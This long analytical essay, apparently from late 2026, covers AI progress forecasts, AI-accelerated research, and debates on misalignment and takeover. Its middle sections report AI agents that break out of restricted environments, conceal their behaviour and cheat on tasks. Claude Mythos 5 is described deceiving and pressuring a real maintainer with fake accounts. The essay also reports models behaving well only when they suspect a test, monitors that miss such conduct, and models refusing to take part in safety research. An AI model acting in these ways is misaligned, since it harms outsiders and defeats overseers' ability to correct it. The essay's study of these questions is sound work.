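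| The "AI 2027" scenario | The largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI researchers (median) | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

The researchers' forecast about mathematics was the furthest off. It comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress, and that Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". Todd himself had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

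The leaders of AI companies made better forecasts than most, though they were somewhat too optimistic. Anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have been about right. According to Todd, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in "AI 2027", which many readers had considered far-fetched. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output or employment by now, which fits the view that organisations adopt AI slowly.

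Specialists have also underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at the evaluation organisation METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had already reached roughly 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour figure is a rough estimate, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the same difficulty in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The exact pace is therefore becoming less certain, even as evidence against a stall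 accumulates.

### Whether AI speeds up its own improvement

AI could improve quickly through human effort alone, so these forecasts do not show whether it is contributing to its own progress. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating this, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

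Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. The result surprised people who already took the danger seriously. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

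The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments started in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic may simply have gained the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI gained a year earlier. OpenAI's progress on a similar index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Nobody attributed that to AI doing research, because the coding agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025. If this explanation is right, each company has had one jump and neither is in a loop of accelerating improvement.

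METR partly accepts this, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% estimate is about the current speed-up and relies on evidence that outsiders can't see. The delayed-jump explanation is therefore still plausible, but it doesn't support predictions of a plateau, because Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed under either explanation.

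A speed-up becomes an explosion only if it continues to feed itself. Suppose that AI research takes 12 months to double a model's capability on some measure, and that each later doubling takes *q* times as long as the one before. Help from better models pushes *q* down, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas pushes it up. If *q* stays below 1, even an endless series of doublings takes a finite time:

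12 + 12*q* + 12*q*² + … = 12 ÷ (1 − *q*) months.

With *q* at 0.8, the doublings take 60 months in total, so progress would become explosive within five years unless a physical limit stopped it. With *q* at 1.1, the tenth doubling alone takes 28 months, and progress gradually slows. METR's finding shows that research has become faster, but not what *q* will be. Cotra assumes that the acceleration compounds when she writes, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

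### The sudden fall in loss

OpenAI's data now include the kind of break that El Louadi said did not exist. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

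The break can be explained without AI doing the research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that arrived in about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its technical problems, applied a backlog of human ideas, and used computing power it already had. If so, the decline should slow once the backlog is gone, which further data could test.

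Broader measures of capability have not shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law research that El Louadi used, published Anthropic's falling loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He warned against relying on loss alone, noting that it leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning. The sevenfold figure is good evidence that pretraining has not stalled, but it doesn't mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast.

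Several sceptical predictions have failed. Progress did not stall in 2025 or 2026, and by autumn 2026 AI was solving important open problems in mathematics, about 28 years earlier than the median researcher had expected. In July 2025 Brookings saw no sign that AI agents were close to doing AI research, but by November 2026 METR attributed most of the acceleration at a leading company to AI. El Louadi's statement that AI does not autonomously sustain its own improvement still holds, because people continue to direct the research.

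### What could still slow AI down

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, accepts much of this evidence but still expects a longer wait. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of "AI 2027", on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects substantial progress in 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. A 20% chance of an explosion within about two years is also far too high to ignore. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, likewise argues that an explosion isn't imminent.

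One good reason for a longer forecast is that well-specified tasks are easier to grade, and therefore to train on, than open-ended work. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR says it is uncertain how the estimate relates to wider real-world ability. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The open-ended research papers that expert reviewers rejected in Kapoor and colleagues' trials also support a longer forecast.

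Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found similarly uneven progress. Three of its four measures accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared, but an index based on a test called WeirdML V2 did not. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent training has not focused on such conditions. Gains from training on one kind of task may therefore not carry over to others.

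Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but takes this objection seriously. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says it is naive to conclude that a model like GPT-6 could automate all office work, because models still lack basic learning abilities that people use in their jobs. But AI research may need fewer of these abilities than most office work. A new training method either lowers the loss or doesn't, so a computer can score a large part of the work. Choosing which methods to try is open-ended, and AI could remain weak at this even as it becomes superhuman at running the experiments.

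Experiments also need chips. If a quarter of the time in AI research went on training runs that can't be shortened, doing everything else instantly would make the research only four times as fast. More efficient methods would loosen this limit by reducing the computation each run needs, but finding those methods takes experiments too. In early 2025, nearly two years ago, OpenAI and Anthropic said they could keep increasing the computing power used for reinforcement learning at the same rate for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

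METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and, according to Globaia, saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the investigation and it may have missed some bottlenecks. This makes an imminent halt unlikely, but it is weak evidence about the 2030s, when a limit on chips or data would matter most on Erdil's forecast.

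Other forecasters have moved their estimates earlier. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or possibly as early as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. These forecasters draw on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among independent forecasters would be. Their estimates are still much earlier than the dates that once made the danger seem remote.

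### How far speed supports the risk argument

Fast progress removes the objection that nobody will build superhuman AI for a very long time, but it does not show that such systems would have bad goals or could take control. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

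How much a shorter forecast should worry someone depends on what they think would happen after superhuman AI arrived. Suppose two people used to give superhuman AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 and now give it 80%. One thinks such AI would have a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so their overall estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. The other thinks the chance is 50%, so theirs rises from 5% to 40%. Both estimates rise eightfold, but the two people still disagree by a factor of fifty, and further measurements of how fast AI is advancing will not resolve that. Erdil and Kokotajlo had a similar disagreement in their debate, over how AI systems would treat people they vastly outnumbered and whether the mostly pleasant behaviour of today's models is good evidence about that.

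Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the safety debate should centre on intelligence explosions. Superhuman AI that arrived gradually in 2040 could still have bad goals, though researchers would have more time to study weaker systems and correct mistakes first. If Patel is right about the dates, researchers may have only a few years to do this.

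## Whether AI systems' behaviour points towards a loss of control

Besides his slower forecast, Erdil is optimistic because he thinks the behaviour of real AI models gives no support to the theory that AI will kill everyone. He and two colleagues argued this a year before he debated Kokotajlo, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Since their essay appeared, AI agents have broken into companies' systems and used false identities to deceive strangers, and some have tried to conceal what they did, so both sides now have much more behaviour to explain.

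### The objection that the theory makes no predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that current training methods produce systems with strange preferences that nobody chose. They compare training to natural selection, which produced a species that loves ice cream, a result nobody could have expected. They argue that once such systems are stronger than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

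Barnett and colleagues reply that a theory about current methods should have implications for current models. They found almost none in the book, whose main chapter on misalignment relies on a conversation between two aliens and a story about a fictional AI company. They ask only for some prediction about weaker systems that could turn out to be false, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof, and they call a theory without such a prediction "functionally unfalsifiable".

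An online appendix to the book lists misbehaviour by real models, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and antisemitic outbursts from the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things, so the list is evidence of human motives rather than alien ones. They add that such behaviour is rare, since millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training and hardly ever catch a model plotting to kill anyone.

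Yudkowsky and Soares discount this record because developers train models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare that to suspecting a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could only change the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, directly adjusts every number that determines the network's behaviour. They think this is more like upbringing than evolution. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

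Finally, they deny that humanity gets only one attempt at controlling powerful AI. They give the example of Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range of power, where developers can find faults and correct them. In their view, OpenAI's models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

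### Replies to the objection

The cookie comparison works because people know from experience that very few colleagues are poisoners. Nobody has that kind of experience with AI systems capable enough to seize power. A friendly model and one pretending to be friendly would behave the same way in ordinary conversation, so even a billion pleasant conversations barely change the odds between them. The conversations are evidence against misaligned systems that are worse at pretending, because their misalignment would have shown by now.

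When the essay was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers raised other problems. One argued that motives needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be a disaster. That is logically right, and it considerably weakens the argument about the appendix. Blackmail is a human habit, but most human blackmailers lack the power to avoid arrest, whereas a superintelligent system might have it.

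Another reader disputed the account of training. Gradient descent can adjust every part of the network, but developers steer it only through a fairly simple scoring rule, chosen largely by trial and error. For example, training could adjust every number in the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place instead of to the coin. But both goals earned the same score, so training did not favour the right one.

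The argument about repeated correction has a similar weakness, because developers can only correct faults they notice. A long middle range gives them more time to look, but it doesn't help them see faults that a model hides or that appear only in situations they never thought to test.

Critics reasonably question how much credit Yudkowsky deserves for predicting misbehaviour, because specialists knew that AI systems could game their scores before he wrote about AI safety. A reader of the essay recalled a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Another example of a model gaming its score is therefore not evidence for Yudkowsky's theory over ordinary engineering knowledge.

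Other observations would better distinguish the two views. The optimists' view would be harder to defend if more capable models misbehaved more, hid their misbehaviour, or continued it after developers had trained them to stop. It would count against the pessimists if misbehaviour kept falling with each generation of models, including in situations that models couldn't tell apart from real use.

### Why some researchers think alignment is tractable

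In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges collects essays arguing that AI is dangerous in the way physics and biology are, perhaps more so, but that doom is far from inevitable. The AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote many of them. He considers alignment of agents based on language models "fairly straightforward" and thinks ordinary research has a good chance of solving it within ten years.

Millidge argues that a model learning to predict human text needs little extra training to learn human values, because people write about them constantly. Recognising a good outcome is also easier than bringing one about. Millidge therefore expects a model's grasp of human values to carry over to new situations at least as well as its abilities do. Like Grace's comparison to faces, this argument better explains how a model could know what people want than why it would act on that knowledge.

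Another essay in the collection, "AI is easy to control", argues that each generation of controllable AI can help people control the next. Millidge is more cautious about recursive self-improvement, and thinks developers would have to keep measuring and correcting a system as it changed.

Gyges also criticises the counting argument, which holds that training will probably produce a schemer because schemers have far more possible goals than honest systems do. Creationists use the same reasoning when they argue that useful proteins are too rare to have evolved. Both arguments assume a random draw from all the possibilities, but neither evolution nor training draws at random. This refutes the counting argument but leaves open which goals training favours.

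Gyges finds some reassurance in how much electricity and hardware AI training needs. A system can't improve itself explosively in somebody's basement, so there are perhaps five companies to watch. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had acted against outside systems.

### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI's best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, which Ball and Mitchell blamed on the company's own carelessness. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the technical reports that followed in August. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), OpenAI's own report also described agents breaking into the company's systems during internal tests. Some left restricted environments, collaborated with other agents or tried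 to conceal their behaviour, and others cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Outside researchers then discovered that OpenAI's agents had been posting on a largely dormant German programming wiki since May. Fortune (2026) reported that the posting lasted roughly two months, and the agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI had known about it for weeks, and Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already.

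Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) write in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that by September OpenAI had published notices on three incidents, including these two, and nine other reports of misalignment. These numbers don't show how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI chose the cases and outsiders don't know how many runs went well. The delay in disclosing the wiki incident is a problem for Barnett and colleagues' argument about repeated correction, since other developers can't learn from a failure until they hear about it.

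There is less evidence from outside the tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, most of which METR believes happened during real use. Of these 24 cases, 21 came from Anthropic's documents, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. In one well-known case, a maintainer of a software library rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. Anthropic describes this case as a warning sign.

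### The test of Claude Mythos 5

Researchers have studied one incident in much more detail. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet.

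UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

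During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had mistaken a real person for a fictional one, the incident would have been a misunderstanding. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested this by restarting the task just before the attack, in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

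As the researchers added clarifications, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs and attacked in the other three.

The researchers also identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, all of which favoured carrying on. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes pointed out that the system's clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning" rather than a lack of ability. They think training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm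 this.

Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents. In July, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had attacked real systems during exercises. A contractor's mistake had left the exercises connected to the internet, although the instructions said they weren't. Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. In September, after finding a fourth case, it withdrew that explanation and also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

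The models in these cases behaved differently. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that a system was real when Anthropic showed them the same evidence without the preceding work. An internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had given permission.

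Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated, pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar severity. This result is reassuring about attacks over the internet, but the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed other kinds of misconduct.

Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught this behaviour, but monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning led them to conclude, as the model had, that the environment was simulated. This casts some doubt on the idea that AI can supervise AI.

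### Whether models sabotage safety research

Barnett and colleagues' hope for gradual correction depends on good safety research, which developers may increasingly leave to AI. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, although two Anthropic models frequently refused to take part. A researcher can respond to a refusal by using another model or doing the work by hand, but may not notice sabotage and so may wrongly conclude that a good safety method has failed.

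### Ordinary failure or early warning

In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviewed Kaplan, a sceptic who teaches at Stanford and has worked on AI since the 1970s (not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan). He calls it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will realise people are exploiting them and rise up. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, though he doesn't think the same is true of agents. He wants people to concentrate on near-term problems such as cybersecurity and product liability.

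Few AI safety researchers expect the uprising that Kaplan describes, since instrumental convergence doesn't require resentment. The 2026 incidents don't appear to have involved resentment either. His preference for treating AI risks as practical problems is better supported. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common factor in the incidents was a lack of monitoring. The programmer Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI had run its agents without isolating them from the network.

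An ordinary failure explains quite well why Mythos 5 created fake accounts. Anthropic had trained the model to complete difficult tasks. The testers asked it to hack something, removed its filters, gave it internet access and didn't watch it closely. When the intended routes failed, it tried others. It treated the maintainer only as a way to reach the data, and an explicit prohibition usually stopped it. On this reading, Mythos 5 was too persistent, and the remedies are better isolation, clearer limits and better training.

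Someone who fears a loss of control can accept all those facts. The model's goal was trivial, but pursuing it still led to deception, extra accounts and pressure on a person who stood in the way, none of which anyone had asked for. When questioned, the model could also identify the harm to a real person, but it acted anyway. A rule against attacking the maintainer helped in the rerun because the researchers already knew what the model was about to do.

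In a model too weak to do much damage, instrumental convergence would look like excessive persistence, with the model treating people as obstacles to its task. That behaviour is therefore not really an alternative to what the theory predicts. The two explanations differ more in what they predict will happen next.

| What to watch | Prediction if these are ordinary failures | Prediction if these are early warnings |
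| --- | --- | --- |
| Better isolation and monitoring | Incidents become rare | Agents increasingly work around both |
| Training against misbehaviour | It falls everywhere | It falls mainly where models suspect a test |
| The purpose of misbehaviour | It serves the assigned task | Some of it serves aims that nobody assigned |
| Longer and harder tasks | Mistakes stay limited to the task | Agents gather more resources and hide more |

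So far the evidence is mixed. Some OpenAI agents have left restricted environments and tried to conceal it, which is consistent with the early-warning reading, but Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task, as the ordinary-failure reading predicts. UK AISI analysed cheating in cyber tests and found that every model cheated sometimes but that more capable models didn't cheat more often, which suggests that training details matter more than raw ability.

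### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated exercises similar to the July one. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it held back, the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
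| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |

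Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse with each release. GPT-5.5 got a perfect score, but mostly because an attack seemed impractical to it. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because the model said in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might behave better if it believed real people were involved.

The improvement at Anthropic has a less welcome explanation. Its later models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and a model that suspects a test may behave well only for the test. A simple calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that Mythos 5.1 was no better than its predecessor, so that it attacked in 60% of the runs where it suspected nothing and never attacked otherwise. If it recognised the test in a share *s* of runs, then

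(1 − *s*) × 60% = 0.3%,

which gives *s* = 99.5%. Test awareness could therefore account for the whole improvement only if the model recognised nearly every test.

Models don't always mention what they have noticed. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

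Anthropic's replication of its Mythos 5 incident showed a smaller improvement. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Opus 5 scored about 1% in one laboratory's test and 30% in another's, so neither figure reliably predicts what it would do elsewhere.

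There is better evidence that training can help. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. Barnett and Millidge expect this kind of correction to work. However, Anthropic made the correction after the incidents, and it acknowledges that its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

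Better average behaviour also may not reduce the danger. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic described Mythos Preview, an earlier model, as both its "best-aligned model" and probably its greatest alignment-related risk to date. The company compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads climbers to more dangerous places. If a new model misbehaves half as often but has ten times as many chances to do serious harm, the expected harm is five times as large.

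Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still judged it very unlikely that its models had severe misalignment that was hidden and present in most situations. It said this judgement could be wrong if models recognise tests more often than the company believes, or if their tendencies change suddenly as they grow more capable. AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic, which would help with the first problem, but testing today's models can't rule out the second.

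## Whether an AI system could take over, and how likely extinction is

An AI system that hid bad intentions from every test would still have to overpower humans to take over. There are eight billion people, and they control the power stations, the armies and the off switches. Sceptics who doubt that a takeover could succeed usually criticise the same scenario.

In the "race" ending of "AI 2027", by AI Futures Project, a superintelligent system conceals its aims until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and spreads factories and solar panels across the land. Eventually people are in its way, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Critics seldom mention the scenario's other ending, in which people slow AI development and keep control.

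Pinker opens his November essay by quoting the scenario's account of the killing, under the heading "Really? Really?" He notes that Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, puts the chance of AI extinguishing humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker reckons this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. He also teases Alexander and his co-authors about calling 2027 the most likely year, when it was only six weeks away. But they gave that date for AI overtaking human researchers, and the deaths in the scenario come three years later.

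Finding an unfamiliar danger hard to believe is weak evidence that it won't happen. *On AI Doom*, an essay by a blogger who also finds AI doom hard to believe, attributes this reaction to the "simulation heuristic", the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily one can picture it. By 2019 specialists had warned of a pandemic for decades, yet the United States had 12 million usable N95 masks against an estimated need of 3.5 billion. Pinker is right, though, that each detail added to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as written. "AI 2027" will almost certainly be wrong in its details, but a different course of events might still lead to the same outcome.

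### How far intelligence goes

*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) responds to a television interview in which Coxon said that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over. Even supposing that they are, that they are superintelligent and that nobody unplugs them, he argues that someone still has to explain how this leads to the death of every last person, and he has never seen anyone do so with "nuance and sophistication". He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt but finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing. He also complains that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how war works and underestimate humanity.

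Yudkowsky and others often argue that we can expect to lose to a superior AI system without knowing how, just as someone playing the best chess engine can be sure of losing without knowing which move will do it. But chess players start with equal pieces. A beginner will beat the engine if it has to give up enough of its pieces, and an AI system facing humanity would start with almost none. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much people hand over before the conflict begins, and in "AI 2027" they hand over nearly everything.

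Grace asks how much intelligence matters compared with money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty. Among people, she finds, it doesn't matter all that much. Someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. Elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than other people, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". Elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. Those who have more power may tend to gain still more, but for a newcomer to take over, the cleverer side would have to win even when its rival starts with more of everything else, and Grace knows of no reason to believe that it would.

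She adds that AI systems would start with particular handicaps. Their owners would collect the money they earned. People would distrust them, since nobody can yet verify what an AI system values, and would sometimes prefer a slower combination of humans and simpler tools. A takeover would also take a great deal of effort. Grace uses herself as an example: she wants some good romance in her life, and controlling the universe would probably help, but the effort required would be absurd. A takeover would presumably take an AI system less effort, but how much less is an empirical question that Grace thinks is missing from the argument for existential risk.

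These comparisons are between individuals of roughly the same kind, and a person with an IQ of 130 can't make a million copies of themselves, as an AI system could. Grace allows for this difference, guessing that AI systems with slightly more total ability than von Neumann could not take over the world, but that systems with the ability of a million human civilisations probably could. The danger then depends on how much AI labour exists, how much of it pursues its own goals, and how quickly the total grows. If it grows over decades, people will have dealt with many small grabs for power before a large one becomes possible.

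Grace's boldest objection is that most of the argument for AI risk also applies to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and a large company can do things far beyond any individual. By the same reasoning they should have destroyed the world, yet people mostly keep them under control. A defender can reply that corporations consist of people, who may refuse to carry out a plan and who would die in an extinction along with everyone else. Grace accepts that such differences might matter, but says they then have to be part of the argument. That seems right, and it suggests that the argument should depend on whether an AI system can do without people, not only on how intelligent it is, since that independence would make it much more dangerous than a corporation.

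### What has killed species before

Richards and colleagues think AI is very far from being able to operate without people. They question the common idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones, because humans are the only example they know of and much simpler organisms have also done enormous damage. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause the loss of three quarters of all species.

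According to Richards and colleagues, one species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, by hunting it, or by altering its climate or habitat. None of these applies to AI at present. It doesn't compete with people for energy and chips, because people supply them. It can't hunt anyone, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people choose to build. Like Pinker, they think a superintelligent system would protect the people it depended on. To manage without people, it would need machines that could run mines, shipping, chip factories and power stations, and robotics advances more slowly than software. If it tried to talk people into doing the work instead, training and software would help them spot the manipulation, much as they do against fraudsters today.

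The Devonian plants are an awkward example for this side of the argument. They changed the air simply by growing, without intelligence, hostility or a plan, and AI safety advocates fear something similar from machines that cover the land with factories. The argument that AI depends on people is sounder while that dependence lasts. Richards and colleagues wrote in July 2023 that a fully automated economy was unlikely "for the foreseeable future". Erdil's forecast that robots will fold laundry at about human speed in 2027 suggests that this is still a fair description of robotics, though it would no longer be safe to assume the same about software.

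### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer works at the RAND Corporation, a research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he says he doubted that AI could cause extinction and proposed a study to find out. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. Their 2025 report examined three ways AI might cause extinction.

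Even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, it probably wouldn't cause human extinction. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would throw up less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

The team was more worried about disease and judged that engineered pandemics were a plausible extinction threat. An infection that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. It would have to kill 99.9999% to leave fewer than 8,000. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves as soon as they understood what was happening.

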